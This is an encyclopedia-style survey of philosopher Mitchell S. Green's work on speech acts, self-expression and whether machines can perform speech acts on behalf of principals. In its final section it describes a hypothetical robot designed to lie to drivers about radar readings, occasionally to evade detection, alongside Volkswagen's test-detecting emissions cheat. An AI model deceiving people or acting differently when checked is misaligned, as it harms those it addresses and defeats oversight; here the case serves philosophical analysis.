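# Mitchell S. Green: philosopher of speech acts, self-expression and artificial speakers

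## Education, academic posts and the study of speech acts

Mitchell S. Green is an American philosopher of language and a professor of philosophy at the University of Connecticut. Most of his work concerns what people do when they speak or otherwise express their states of mind, including how an utterance becomes a promise or an assertion, how a frown expresses a feeling, and how such behaviour might relate to animal signals. In the 2020s he has also written about machines that produce sentences and whether they mean anything by them.

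### Career and books

Green's 2022 curriculum vitae lists three degrees in philosophy: a B.A. from the University of California, Berkeley (1985), a B.Phil. from New College, Oxford (1987) and a Ph.D. from the University of Pittsburgh (1993). His interest in philosophy began more or less by accident. In UConn's teaching profile *Mitchell Green*, he recalls wandering into a Berkeley course on Aristotle to see whether people really spent their time on someone dead for over two thousand years. His first two theses dealt with causation and with scientific theories. His doctoral thesis, "Illocutions and Attitudes", was about speech acts, also called illocutions, and their relation to states of mind. The logician Nuel Belnap and the philosopher Joseph Camp advised it.

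Green then taught at the University of Virginia for twenty years, as assistant professor from 1993, associate professor from 1999 and full professor from 2009, before moving to Connecticut in 2013. In *Mitchell Green, Philosopher of Language, Mind, Joins UConn Faculty* (2013), he told UConn Today that he wanted to work with linguists and psychologists and had spent much of the previous few years reading technical literature on how birds and insects communicate. He was still at Connecticut in February 2026, when Daily Nous, in *Philosophia's Outstanding Referee Award* (2026), also identified him as editor-in-chief of *Philosophia*, a general philosophy journal. He has held that post since 2022.

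Green's main books are *Engaging Philosophy* (2006), a short introduction to philosophy; *Self-Expression* (2007), a theory of how behaviour makes a state of mind available to others; *Know Thyself* (2018), on the value and limits of self-knowledge; and *The Philosophy of Language* (2021). Two journals have devoted whole issues to his research. *Grazer Philosophische Studien* published nine essays by other scholars in 2019, edited by Jan G. Michel, who later wrote with Green about machines. *Organon Filozofia* published six in 2021.

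Green has also put much effort into teaching outside universities. In 2008 he founded Project High-Phi, which supports philosophy in American high schools. He also directed summer institutes for teachers and ran Connecticut's High School Ethics Bowl, a contest in which school teams argue over philosophical questions. His online course on self-knowledge had about 75,000 students in 2013.

### "The bull is about to charge"

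The easiest introduction to his main subject is his article *Speech Acts* in the online Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He first published it in 2007 and has revised it since. The current version dates from 2020, according to the copyright line in its *Notes to Speech Acts*.

The study of speech acts in the English-speaking world goes back to the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, whose *How to Do Things with Words* came out in 1962. Austin noticed that many sentences with the grammar of a statement don't serve to report anything. Someone who says "I promise to meet you tomorrow" in the right circumstances is making a promise, not describing one. The German philosopher Adolf Reinach had anticipated much of this in 1913 with a theory of "social acts". Austin's circle hoped that attention to ordinary language would dissolve the old problems of philosophy. Green thinks this revolution never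 came, but that the notion of a speech act is among the things that survived.

A farmer shouts "The bull is about to charge" to a hiker crossing her field. A vet watching from behind a wall says the same sentence into a recorder as a report, and an actor says it in a play. Each performs what Austin called a locutionary act, which is uttering a sentence with a definite meaning. The content of the sentence is what it literally expresses in its setting, here the proposition that a certain bull is about to charge. The farmer and the vet put forward the same content in different ways, and the way a speaker puts content forward is the force of the utterance. The farmer has warned the hiker, while the vet has asserted something. Warning and asserting are illocutionary acts, or speech acts. The actor's words mean as much as theirs, but the actor has not warned anyone or asserted anything.

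In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, Green argued against the view that force is just unpronounced content. On that view, the farmer's full sentence was "I warn you that the bull is about to charge". But this sentence also has a content, which she must put forward with some force, such as that of an assertion. By the same reasoning, her full sentence was really "I assert that I warn you that the bull is about to charge", and so on without end. The view therefore absurdly implies that she said infinitely many things to the hiker.

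The philosopher L. J. Cohen raised a related objection in 1964. He argued that if the farmer says "I warn you", the meaning of her words already makes her utterance a warning, so the concept of force is unnecessary. Green answers that a person can say "I promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" while asleep and promise nothing. Meaning contributes to force, but force also depends on the speaker's seriousness and the circumstances. I think this reply succeeds, and the example of the actor supports the same point with a speaker who is awake.

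Suppose the hiker believes the farmer, gets frightened and runs. Convincing and frightening are perlocutionary acts: the farmer performs them by warning the hiker, and they depend on the warning's effect on the hiker. She can warn the hiker just by saying "I hereby warn you", but she can't convince the hiker just by saying "I hereby convince you". Green reserves "perlocution" for the characteristic aims of speech acts, which he compares to biological functions. Producing belief can be the aim of assertion even if a given speaker expects to produce none, just as wings are for flying even though some winged creatures don't fly. Other philosophers use the word for any effect of speaking, including annoyance.

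### From saying to meaning

That contrast suggests a test for speech acts, which Green calls "saying makes it so". An act is a speech act if a person can perform it by saying that she is doing so. Promising, resigning, asking and asserting pass the test, while insulting, persuading and losing ten pounds fail. In the earlier version of the entry, Green called this a necessary and perhaps sufficient condition, but noted the awkward case of "I am causing molecular agitation", since saying this causes some. In the current version he calls the test too inclusive because it lets in whispering, and one can whisper nonsense without meaning anything. He therefore redefines a speech act as a type of act that one can perform by *speaker meaning* that one is doing so.

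The amendment may not be enough. I can whisper "I am whispering" and mean it. To exclude whispering, Green has to rely on the word "by". I whisper by lowering my voice, not by meaning anything, whereas my meaning to promise is part of what makes my words a promise. That seems right, but the account then depends heavily on "by", and the same difficulty about "makes" is already noted in the earlier version.

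The concept of speaker meaning comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice, who in 1957 separated two uses of "mean". When a bull's lowered head means that it is about to charge, the head is a sign of what is coming, but when the farmer means something by her shout, she is trying to communicate something. What she means can also go beyond linguistic meaning, which is what her words conventionally mean in English. If she shouts "The bull is about to charge", she may well mean that the hiker should climb a wall, even though the sentence doesn't mention climbing one.

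Grice built up his account by ruling out cases. Someone who secretly leaves Smith's handkerchief at a crime scene wants the police to suspect Smith, but doesn't mean that Smith is guilty, since the plan depends on concealment. Openness isn't sufficient either, in Grice's view. Herod, presenting Salome with the severed head of St John, openly lets her know that John is dead, but she can see it for herself and need not take Herod's word. So Grice required that the speaker

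- intend to produce an effect in an audience,
- intend the audience to recognise that intention, and
- intend the effect to come about at least partly through that recognition.

The farmer meets all three conditions if the hiker has her back to the bull. If the farmer silently turns her round to look at it, the third condition fails.

Green thinks these conditions are too strict. A mathematics teacher who proves a theorem wants the class to believe it because of the proof, not because they recognise what the teacher intends, yet the teacher surely still means the theorem. People also speak to newborn babies and to photographs of the dead, and mean what they say, without intending to change what anyone thinks. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong had proposed loosening Grice's account by replacing intentions with objectives. To intend a result, one must believe one can bring it about,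 but a farmer shouting into a gale can have the hiker's escape as her objective without believing that. Green sees some similarity between this and his own view, but denies that the change saves Grice's account, because a parent reciting Spinoza to a newborn need not have the objective of affecting the child either.

Green defines speaker meaning in terms of overtness rather than effects on an audience. To speaker-mean something is to make some aspect of one's commitments or state of mind manifest, and to make it manifest that one is doing so. In his example, a man means that it is raining without saying so. After a heated argument about the weather, he marches to the closet while staring at his opponent, then storms out, ostentatiously putting on an overcoat. If he had just fetched the coat, an onlooker might still have concluded that it was raining, but he would not have meant anything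 by it.

Force then depends on which commitment the speaker makes overt. Someone who asserts that the bull is about to charge is wrong if it isn't, and must answer the challenge "How do you know?" or take the claim back. Someone who conjectures it can also be wrong, but needs only some reason for thinking so. A guess requires no reason. This also explains why force belongs in a theory of communication and loudness does not, although neither follows from content, since how loudly someone speaks is usually not part of how they mean what they say.

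### Conventions, actors and intentions

Green presents the distinction between force and content as a central tenet of the field, though its details are disputed. He also takes a side in the debate over the role of convention. Everyone agrees that conventions give words their meanings. Austin held that each speech act needs a further convention, "an accepted conventional procedure having a certain conventional effect". His student John Searle compared speaking to marking a ballot paper, where an X counts as a vote only because of the rules, though he allowed exceptions, such as a dog asking to go out. The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson disagreed in 1964, arguing that a person can entreat someone without using a conventional gesture, such as kneeling with raised arms, or any other conventional means, so long as the intention is plain.

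Green agrees with Strawson on this question. Christening a ship or appointing a treasurer requires an established procedure and the right authority. Without them, the attempt is what Austin called a misfire, and no christening or appointment takes place. But the farmer needs no special procedure to give a warning, and can do it with a gesture instead of words.

Green disagrees with intention-based theorists about what else a speech act requires. Searle had claimed that, given certain conditions, I succeed in telling you something as soon as you recognise what I am trying to tell you. Green imagines a suitor, blushing and fumbling for a ring, whose purpose is clear to Sidney but who still hasn't asked Sidney anything. Likewise, a dying uncle who is visibly trying to leave someone his fortune leaves nothing if he dies before saying so. The uncle is the weaker example, since bequests depend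 on legal procedure and the case therefore also fits Austin's view. Green concludes that a speech act requires the intentional undertaking of a publicly accessible commitment. He concedes, however, that if a person is completely paralysed, a brain scan that reveals the effort to speak might justify others in treating that effort as a speech act.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that no linguistic device could guarantee that a sentence is an assertion, because actors and jokers would borrow it for effect. R. M. Hare replied that a society could adopt a convention by which certain words performed a speech act even on stage. Green doubts that this could work for assertion, because no convention could make an actor who says that a bull is about to charge believe it or intend to assert it. He argues that a language can have a conditional sign of force, such as "as is the case"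 in "If, as is the case, the bull is about to charge, we should leave." An actor can say this sentence and remain uncommitted, but anyone who asserts the whole sentence is also committed to the claim that the bull is about to charge.

Commitments of this kind have a logic of their own. The farmer, in warning, also asserts that the bull is about to charge; the vet, in asserting it, does not warn. Their content is identical, so a logic of contents alone cannot capture the difference. Green's proposal, from a paper of 2000, pairs each content *A* with a mode of commitment Δ, such as assertion or conjecture:

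The sequence ⟨Δ₁A₁, …, ΔₙAₙ, ΔB⟩ is *illocutionarily valid* if and only if a speaker committed to each Aᵢ under mode Δᵢ is also committed to B under mode Δ.

Suppose the vet asserts that any bull with its head down is about to charge, and that this bull has its head down. He is then committed to the conclusion that this bull is about to charge, and a listener may ask how he knows it, although he hasn't asserted it. (If asserting something meant asserting everything that follows from it, a single assertion would include infinitely many others.) If he had only conjectured the two premises, he would still be committed to the conclusion, but "How do you know?" would be out of place.

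Green allows that someone could perform a speech act she did not intend if several others she did intend together amounted to it, since speakers rarely see everything that follows from what they say. But he finds it hard to see how anyone could perform a speech act without intending to perform any.

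## Self-expression and self-knowledge in Green's books

People often reveal their states of mind without intending to perform any speech act. If the farmer finds that the hiker has left her gate open, she may scowl before deciding how to react, and the hiker can tell that she is angry. In *Self-Expression*, Green (2007) offered a theory of what such a scowl has in common with a sincere assertion. In his later book on self-knowledge, he asks how well people know their own states of mind.

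### Showing and signalling

To show something, in Green's sense, is to make it knowable to an observer in the right position. Someone hunting for his keys makes it knowable that he doesn't know where they are, whether or not he wants to and whether or not anyone is watching. Showing also requires that the thing be there. The vet can't show that the bull is about to charge if it isn't. The Polish philosopher Maciej Witek (2021), in *Self-Expression in Speech Acts*, illustrates the three kinds of showing that Green distinguishes:

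- *Showing that something is so* gives an observer enough evidence to know a fact. Calculations can show that there is a black hole at the centre of the Milky Way.
- *Showing a thing* makes it perceptible, as when someone uncovers his mosquito bites.
- *Showing how something looks or feels* lets an observer know what it is like. A drawing can show friends how a new house looks.

A signal is a feature that conveys information, true or false, and that evolution or a maker designed to do so. A poisonous tree frog's bright colours signal to predators that it is bad to eat. Sweating shows that a person is hot, but its function is to cool the body, so it isn't a signal. Green (2019), in *From Signaling and Expression to Conversation and Fiction*, also distinguishes signals from cues. The carbon dioxide people breathe out is a cue, because mosquitoes use it to find them but people don't breathe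 out to inform mosquitoes.

The 2007 definition combines the two concepts. Let A be an agent, and let B be a cognitive, affective or experiential state of a kind that A can know by introspection. Then A expresses her B if and only if

- A is in B, and
- something A does both shows and signals her B.

A state of mind can cause behaviour that doesn't express it. Skow (2022), in *Review of Self-Expression by Mitchell Green*, gives the example of someone who has taken a lot of anger-management classes and starts to meditate because she is angry. Her meditation doesn't express her anger, so the example counts against the simpler theory that behaviour expresses whatever state of mind causes it. Green can explain why, since meditating isn't designed to convey information about anger. His separate requirement of showing rules out faked expressions.

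### Scowls, songs and brain scans

The farmer's scowl meets both conditions if she really is angry and if scowls evolved to convey anger. If she is only pretending to be angry to frighten the hiker, she is like a harmless frog with a poisonous frog's colours. Her scowl still signals anger, but it doesn't show anger and so doesn't express it.

A scowl that begins involuntarily can also become deliberate communication. If the farmer could smooth her face but keeps scowling for a reason, and makes this plain, she speaker-means that she is angry, because she is openly showing it.

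Green holds that the hiker can literally see her anger. He thinks an emotion is a bundle of feelings, bodily changes, behaviour and facial expressions, so someone who perceives a characteristic part of it normally perceives the emotion, just as someone who sees the front of a house sees the house. Some psychologists doubt that emotions have the same facial expressions in every culture. Green replies that even if they don't, each person may have characteristic expressions that friends and relatives learn to read.

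A song may be melancholy even though its composer was happy and the musicians were calm, so there may be no sadness for it to show. Green says such a song is *expressive of* sadness without expressing anyone's sadness, and he says the same of an actor who plays a sad character while feeling fine. A sneer is expressive of contempt, whatever the person sneering feels, because people typically make that kind of face to express contempt.

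That explanation doesn't carry over easily to music, since few people express their sadness by playing a string quartet. Green's hypothesis about music relies on the matches people find between senses, such as between high notes and bright colours. *The Origins of Meaning and the Nature of Speech Acts* (Witek 2021) describes how Marina Bakalova develops the idea. She represents a piece of music as a path through a space with several dimensions, including time. A sequence of feelings occupies a region of the same space. If the path and the region roughly overlap, the music can show a suitable listener how that sequence feels.

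Brain scans caused Green to change the definition. Dorit Bar-On and James Sias pointed out that a frightened person could hand over a scan with the pattern of activity typical of fear. She would show her fear, and perhaps signal it, but she wouldn't seem to be expressing it. In 2019 Green therefore required that a person show and signal her state *in a manner appropriate to* a state of that kind. He now distinguished four kinds of mental state, adding the conative ones, which are directed at action:

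| Kind of state | Examples | Typical way of expressing it |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | beliefs, knowledge of facts | language |
| Conative | intentions, desires, preferences | often visible in behaviour, such as reaching for a cup |
| Affective | emotions, moods | making the state perceptible, as with a scowl |
| Experiential | how something looks, sounds or feels | art or figures of speech, such as "You could've heard a pin drop" |

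The scan doesn't express fear because it doesn't make any characteristic feature of fear perceptible. But a slur spoken in a flat voice doesn't make any characteristic feature of contempt perceptible either, and Green accepts that a slur can express contempt through its conventional meaning. He adds that scans might become expressions too if people came to use them that way. What counts as "appropriate" therefore depends partly on custom, and the new clause alone can't settle an unfamiliar case.

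### How an assertion can show a belief

The hiker may see the farmer's anger, but nobody can see the vet's belief that the bull is about to charge. The vet's assertion can show that belief only if it is strong evidence for it. It is not obvious how it could be, since the vet could say the same words without believing them.

Biologists face the same problem with animal signals. If harmless frogs can copy the colours of poisonous ones, they get protection without making poison. They multiply, and predators may stop heeding the colours. Signals that are hard to fake can remain reliable. Some, called indices, are hard to fake because of physical limits. Green suggests that tears of grief are an index, since most people can't produce them at will. Others, called handicaps, are hard to fake because they burden the animal that produces them. A peacock's long tail slows him down and makes him easier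 for predators to spot, so a weak peacock who grew one would probably not survive long.

In a 2009 paper on speech acts and the handicap principle, Green argued that assertions are handicaps. Under the norm that governs them, speakers must believe what they assert or be liable to lose credibility. A speaker therefore stakes some of their reputation on an assertion, and a listener can reason that the speaker wouldn't make it without knowing it was true. Green's examples of people who risk their credibility include reporters who file invented stories and scientists who publish fudged data. Similar norms connect promises with intentions and apologies with regret. Such norms also distinguish assertion from conjecture, since only an assertion expresses a belief as justified in the way knowledge requires.

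Green argues in an essay on assertion and convention that kinds of speech act, along with these norms, evolved culturally rather than genetically, as institutions that help people do things such as permit, guarantee and forbid.

Peter Graham objected in 2020 that the norms of assertion are deterrents instead. A peacock's tail burdens him even if he is healthy, whereas a deterrent penalizes those who break a rule. In 2025 Bruner replied in *Assertions* that both mechanisms may be at work, but that deterrents will often fail to provide strong evidence of belief. Honest speakers do risk losing credibility if they turn out to be wrong, but the risk is tiny when nobody can check. If the vet says that he dreamt about a bull last night, he has almost nothing to lose by lying. This is a serious problem for Green because his definition requires evidence strong enough for knowledge. If the evidence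 is weaker, even a sincere assertion may fail to express the speaker's belief.

The theory also suggests a solution to a puzzle named after the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore. "It is raining but I don't believe it" is an absurd thing to assert, yet it could be true, since rain doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. The conflict is between the content and the act of asserting it. In asserting that it is raining, the speaker gives her listeners evidence that she believes it, and she then tells them that she doesn't. If she is sincere in the first half, the second half is false. There is no such conflict if she says that it is raining but her brother doesn't believe it, or if she merely supposes that it is raining and she doesn't believe it.

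Green, who also co-edited a book on Moore's paradox, treats this kind of absurdity as the sign that a speech act expresses a state of mind. "I promise to come, but I don't intend to" is absurd in the same way. "I appoint you treasurer, but I don't want you to have the job" is ungracious but not absurd, and the appointment still takes effect.

### Must expression show, and must it signal?

Davis (2008), in *Expressing, meaning, showing, and intending to indicate*, accepts that self-expression sometimes shows a state of mind but denies that it must. On his view, the speaker need only intend to indicate the state, and an indication can be too weak to give anyone knowledge of it. Green requires showing because "express" comes from a Latin word for pressing out, and its central modern uses still imply reliable evidence. Etymology is a weak argument for this requirement. A better one is that the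 requirement explains how expression lets people know each other's minds, which is what the theory set out to explain.

In 2010 the journal *Acta Analytica* ran a symposium on the book. One objection was that not all expression is communication. A vein bulging on an angry man's forehead shows others that he is angry, and people naturally count it as expressive, though it probably didn't evolve to inform anyone. Likewise, a spiteful remark can express a need for revenge even if neither the speaker nor evolution designed it to reveal that need. On this view, behaviour is expressive if it helps others make sense of a person's mind, whether or not it is a signal.

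The symposium also questioned whether people see emotions. Someone can see a father in his son's face when the father is absent, so talk of seeing hatred in someone's eyes is weak evidence that the hatred itself is seen. But the son's face isn't part of the father, whereas people see a house by seeing its front, which is part of it. The dispute therefore depends on whether a scowl is part of anger or only an effect of it.

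In *Replies to Eriksson, Martin and Moore* (2010), Green responded on both signalling and the perception of emotions. His 2019 article keeps the requirement of design. He writes that a change in the skin's electrical conductance may reveal anxiety, but that this isn't enough to express it. In his 2007 book, Green did not count a blush as an expression of embarrassment, though he allowed that biologists might discover that blushing evolved as a signal. By 2019 he thought it might well have evolved to indicate that a person knows she has broken a social norm. If so, she can express embarrassment by blushing against her will.

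The bulging vein remains excluded unless it has a similar history. Green accepts that, on his view, new discoveries in genetics or the fossil record could show that smiles don't express happiness. That is hard to believe if "express" has its ordinary meaning, since people apply the word without knowing any evolutionary history. It is easier to accept if Green is introducing a technical concept for one important kind of expression.

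Bäckström, in *Must Expression Be Instrumental?*, attacks the same requirement with an example that Green had found difficult. In George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, Rosamond Vincy twists her neck in a way that expresses her obstinacy. The movement is new, so evolution didn't design it as a signal, and Rosamond didn't plan it as one. Bäckström argues that her obstinacy takes shape in the twist, so she couldn't first have known it and then chosen a movement to convey it. Green had allowed that an expressive act might help to constitute the state it expresses. That answers the objection about timing, but the twist still wasn't designed as a signal, which makes it a stronger counterexample than the blush.

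### Witek on speech acts

Witek's objections concern Green's extension of the theory to language. Green says that expressive norms help a speaker indicate the force of an utterance by enabling her to show her state of mind. But the vet shows his belief by asserting something. If listeners have to use that belief to work out that he is asserting it, they need to know the force in order to discover it, so Witek concludes that the account is circular. One of the paper's referees suggested saying instead that the norms both enable speakers to show their states of mind and determine which replies are appropriate, but don't do one by means of the other. Green would have to change little, since he could keep the handicap account of belief. Witek himself thinks that wording, grammar and tone of voice can indicate force, and that the norms mainly help listeners judge whether to trust a speaker.

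The fake scowl is also a difficult case, because Green holds that if the farmer openly fakes a scowl, she still speaker-means that she is angry, though she can't show anger she doesn't have. Witek proposes that she shows a commitment to being angry. He calls this meaning "proto-illocutionary" because the commitment isn't the specific kind that an assertion or a conjecture carries.

Finally, some thoughts exist only because someone expresses them. If Peter tells people who know nothing about his family, "I have to pick up my sister at the airport", he treats the fact that he has a sister as shared information, though he didn't take it to be shared before he spoke. Witek presents such cases as an addition to Green's theory, and they fit Green's remark that an expressive act may help to constitute a state of mind.

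### *Know Thyself*

In *Know Thyself*, Green (2018) turns from how people know other minds to how they know their own. This short introduction traces an argument from the value of self-knowledge to growing doubts about introspection. It starts with Socrates, who told the jury at his trial that the unexamined life is not worth living. Descartes thought that a person examining her own mind has an especially secure kind of knowledge. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle replied that people learn about themselves in much the same way as they learn about others, and that minds are not private inner theatres. According to Class Central's *Know Thyself*, Green uses Ryle in the accompanying course to show that people can gain self-knowledge by looking outward.

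The next chapters are about what introspection misses. Freud held that people keep painful wishes out of their own awareness. Psychologists have since described an "adaptive unconscious", fast mental processing that stays outside awareness simply because the mind works more efficiently that way. People also mislead themselves, which Green connects with implicit bias, disagreement between equally well-informed people, and intellectual humility. In the last two chapters, he asks what a person is and considers the Buddhist challenge that there may be no self to know.

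Empathy is one remedy, because it helps people see themselves through others' eyes. In the 2019 article Green distinguishes it from catching someone's mood and from feeling sorry for them. Someone who empathises with a grieving friend is acquainted with some feature of grief and uses that acquaintance to imagine her situation. A person who has never grieved can get it from a good novel, since a novelist can show how grief feels.

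The article also no longer limits self-expression to states that a person can introspect, a restriction Green now considered unnecessary. The change fits the book's doubts about introspection. The farmer may scowl out of resentment she has never noticed and learn of it from the hiker's reaction.

The book accompanies a free series of online courses that Green's university created with the University of Edinburgh. According to Coursera's *Know Thyself*, students examine their own dreams and try meditation. More than 82,000 people have enrolled in the first course. The second uses the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's work to argue that one important kind of rationality depends on emotion.

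### Organic meaning

Speaker meaning is demanding because it requires a creature to have overt intentions. Yet biologists say a prairie dog's alarm call means a predator is near, and a millipede's glow means the animal is toxic, without attributing such intentions to either.

Green says that animal signals have a third kind of meaning, *organic meaning*, which he defines roughly as being designed to convey information. It differs from what Grice called natural meaning because it can be false. Anyone who says that those clouds mean rain is committed to there being rain, but an animal can signal that it is toxic when it isn't. The designer can be natural selection or a person, so Green could later ask whether machines signal with sentences. Some animal signals are closer to language because the animals can repeat them, separate them from their own bodies and perhaps combine them, but Green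 doesn't claim that any animal can build endlessly many messages this way.

He developed the idea in another 2019 paper to help explain how human communication evolved. If the only options were natural signs and speaker meaning, our ancestors would have had to acquire complicated intentions about other minds in a single step. Organic meaning is an intermediate step, since neither the signaller nor the receiver has to think about what the other is thinking.

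Mateusz Włodarczyk, whose 2021 criticism Witek summarises, doubts that this fills the gap. He argues that Green explains what the signals are for but not which mechanisms produce them or how they develop, and that organic meaning is only a special case of natural meaning. Deceptive signals count against that last claim, since natural meaning can't be false. Włodarczyk's other objection is harder to answer. In distinctively human communication, one person directs another's attention to a third thing, as the farmer does when she points at the bull. Most of Green's examples, such as a frog warning a predator about itself, involve only two parties. Alarm calls are about a third thing, the predator, but a prairie dog can give one without trying to direct anyone's attention. Green's account doesn't explain how our ancestors began trying to direct each other's attention.

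## Whether a machine can perform a speech act for someone else

Organic meaning allows a frog to convey information without thinking about its audience. The idea applies equally well to a machine built to produce sentences. In the early 2020s, Green began to ask whether such a machine could also perform speech acts.

Green wrote about this question with Jan G. Michel, a philosopher at the University of Düsseldorf who had edited the 2019 journal issue on Green's research. According to Green's curriculum vitae, the two had organised a workshop on signalling, expression and conversation at the University of Münster in May 2017. Green held a fellowship at Ruhr University Bochum in 2020–21 and gave a talk there in November 2020 to a research group on machines and language. The journal *Minds and Machines* received their paper on 1 January 2021 and published it in January 2022, ten months before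 the release of ChatGPT.

In *What Might Machines Mean?* (2022), Green and Michel argue that some possible machines could perform speech acts on behalf of people or organisations. They think this matters partly because conversations consist of speech acts, so a machine that could perform them would come closer to really conversing. It also matters morally, since people blame someone who makes a promise without planning to keep it. If machines could make promises, or recognise promises that people made to them, people and machines might have obligations to each other. That would conflict with the common view that machines lack the moral standing of persons.

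### Signalling with sentences

A robot vacuum cleaner pursues a goal, since it keeps adjusting its movements until it has finished, but nobody needs to credit it with a plan in order to explain this. Many machines, such as doorbells and odometers, also signal in Green's sense. Machines that generate sentences can signal with language, which Green and Michel call *verbal signalling*. They give a sufficient condition for it:

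If a language-generating system is designed to convey the information its sentences encode, it verbally signals the information encoded in an indicative sentence when it produces that sentence.

They represent that information as ⟦S⟧, the set of possible situations in which S is true. When the system produces S, it signals that the actual situation is one of these. Suppose the farmer fits her gate with a device that turns sensor readings into sentences, and it displays "The bull is in this field". The device verbally signals that the bull is there, even if a faulty sensor has made the signal false.

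The condition depends on what the sentence means and what the device was designed to do. A device can meet it without having anything like a mind, so meeting it doesn't yet amount to warning or telling anyone anything. Philosophers usually hold that warning and telling require intentions, which many people hesitate to ascribe to a machine.

### Objectives instead of intentions

To narrow the gap, Green and Michel use Armstrong's proposal to replace intentions with objectives, although Green had earlier denied that it rescues Grice's account of speaker meaning. Some intentions seem to involve consciousness. A person who intends to do something but hasn't started typically has mental images, inner speech and impulses. The concept of an objective doesn't imply any of these, so something without consciousness might have one. Of the four kinds of mental state that Green distinguishes, only the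 cognitive and conative ones are needed, and Green and Michel see no reason why these couldn't occur without emotions or experiences.

They count a representation inside a machine as a belief if

- (a) it has the form of a proposition, such as "The marble is in the bowl",
- (b) the machine treats it as corresponding to how the world is,
- (c) the machine is complex and perceptive enough to have the relevant concepts, so that it can tell marbles from dice and cumquats, and
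- (d) the machine can draw inferences from it, for example that the marble is not in the cup.

The conditions for having an objective parallel those for having a belief. The representation can also be a command, such as "Put the marble in the bowl", and the machine must treat it as corresponding to how the world is to be changed. People are justified in ascribing beliefs and objectives to a machine if the best explanation of what it does must include them. Green and Michel deliberately don't say whether a machine with such states would have a mind.

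### A letter from the State of Missouri

People can also speak for others. When a spokesperson says "The City Council approves the expenditure of funds for a new bus station", the council, not the spokesperson, approves the spending. She may even have voted against it. She is a proxy, and the council is her principal.

A proxy can also put into words what the principal is already committed to. If Missouri taxes all income at 6%, it is committed to demanding $3,000 from someone who earns $50,000, just as the vet was committed to a conclusion he hadn't asserted. The state employs tax collectors to make the demand. Green and Michel imagine one of them writing to a taxpayer who has paid $1,234 of the $1,432 she owes. The collector asks for the remaining $198 and adds that she will owe another 10% of that balance if she doesn't pay by 30 June.

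The collector presumably has some objective in writing, such as informing the taxpayer, but Green and Michel doubt that he needs what they call a *reflexive* objective, one that works partly through her recognising it, as in Grice's account. He makes assertions, a request and a warning as long as the state has authorised him and he stays within its commitments. As evidence, they point out that the taxpayer will feel that someone has told her she underpaid and warned her to pay soon. The collector could also lie on the state's behalf by manipulating the figures. Green's own theory requires meaning to be overt, and they suggest that the collector's appeal to a public institution makes his meaning overt.

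If this is right, a proxy needs less insight into other minds than Grice's account requires. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that language models can't understand causal relations, so they can't understand other minds, and so they can't perform speech acts. Even if the first two steps were correct, the third wouldn't obviously follow for a machine in the tax collector's position.

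### Traffic I and RobotCop

Green and Michel then imagine two machines that enforce speed limits in the German district of Uckermark. The first, Traffic I, consists of roadside cameras connected to a system that writes letters. It informs a driver, for example, that he was travelling at 100 km/h in an 80 km/h zone and must pay 50 euros. Traffic I verbally signals that he owes the money. Green and Michel doubt that it asserts this because, like an automated supermarket till, it has goals but no objectives.

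Its successor, RobotCop, is a fleet of robots that patrol the hard shoulder with cameras and laser guns. They follow the weather forecast and use ten years of traffic statistics to predict accidents. One robot reports a speeding driver to another, which stops the driver, tells him the charge and asks about the circumstances. Depending on his answers, it gives him a warning or a fine of up to 20 euros.

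On duty, these robots behave with roughly the sophistication of human officers. People explain what officers do by their beliefs and desires, and Green and Michel think people can legitimately explain what the robots do in the same way. They add that a purely neurological explanation of an officer's behaviour wouldn't discredit the ordinary one, because the ordinary one is usually far simpler. Presumably, describing every calculation in a RobotCop's neural network wouldn't discredit the ordinary explanation of its behaviour either.

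Their argument has three lines:

1. Some machines verbally signal as proxies for a principal, and these signals are within the scope of the principal's commitments. (Traffic I supports this premise.)
2. When a machine does this, it performs a speech act by producing sentences with communicative objectives and without reflexive ones. (RobotCop supports this premise.)
3. So some machines perform speech acts by producing sentences with communicative objectives and without reflexive ones.

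"Some machines" here means technologically possible machines. Green and Michel didn't know of any that had been built, so the argument doesn't show that any machine in 2022 performed speech acts.

The argument also conflicts with what Green and Michel say about Traffic I, their example for the first premise. The second premise applies to every machine that meets the description in the first, so it follows that Traffic I has communicative objectives and performs speech acts. But Green and Michel say that Traffic I has no objectives, and for that reason they doubt that it asserts anything. If they are right about Traffic I, their second premise is false.

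They don't discuss this problem, but a small change would solve it. The objectives can become part of the description of the machine:

1. Some technologically possible machines verbally signal as proxies, within the scope of their principal's commitments and with communicative objectives.
2. Any machine that does this performs a speech act on its principal's behalf, even if it has no reflexive objectives.
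3. So some technologically possible machines perform speech acts without reflexive objectives.

RobotCop now supports the first premise, the tax collector supports the second, and Traffic I is no longer relevant. Green and Michel probably had this in mind.

The repaired argument still leaves open what the machine's objectives contribute. A driver who opens a letter from Traffic I will feel that someone has told him he was speeding and warned him to pay on time. If officials had rigged the cameras, he could fairly complain that the municipality had lied to him. This is the same evidence that Green and Michel find in the Missouri letter. It is natural to conclude that the municipality asserts something through Traffic I, much as it could through a printed form. RobotCop's objectives may be a reason to say that the robot also performs the act, but the driver owes the fine whether or not it does.

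The same distinction matters for Green's encyclopedia entry, where he found it hard to see how anyone could perform a speech act without intending to perform any. RobotCop would do that if it has only objectives and not intentions. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the necessary intention can belong to the police department, which deployed the robots to warn and fine people.

### Cheap speech acts and lying robots

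Green and Michel consider the objection that their argument makes speech acts too easy to perform. An organisation can appoint almost anything as its proxy, and some speech acts take effect by convention, largely regardless of what the speaker intends. In the Sunni practice of triple talaq, for example, a husband divorces his wife by saying one word three times. The objection is that RobotCop may perform speech acts only in this undemanding way. Green and Michel agree that a proxy needs no particular mental abilities to be appointed, but reply that warning and asserting don't depend on special conventions, and that RobotCop can do both. This shows that convention can't fully explain RobotCop's speech acts, but the rest of the explanation might be the department's endorsement of its words rather than RobotCop's own abilities.

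Another objection is that machines can't assert because they can't lie. The critic argues that only something that can lie can assert, that lying is immoral, and that nobody can judge a machine morally except as a way of judging the people who built it.

Green and Michel accept that a machine that makes assertions could lie. They define lying, for assertions, as asserting something one doesn't believe, and don't require an intention to deceive. Volkswagen had designed cars to mask their exhaust emissions when they detected a test. Similarly, a police force could design RobotCops to tell a driver who disputes a speeding charge, "My radar registered that you were traveling 10 km/h over the speed limit", whether or not the robots believed it. The robots might do this only a quarter of the time to avoid detection.

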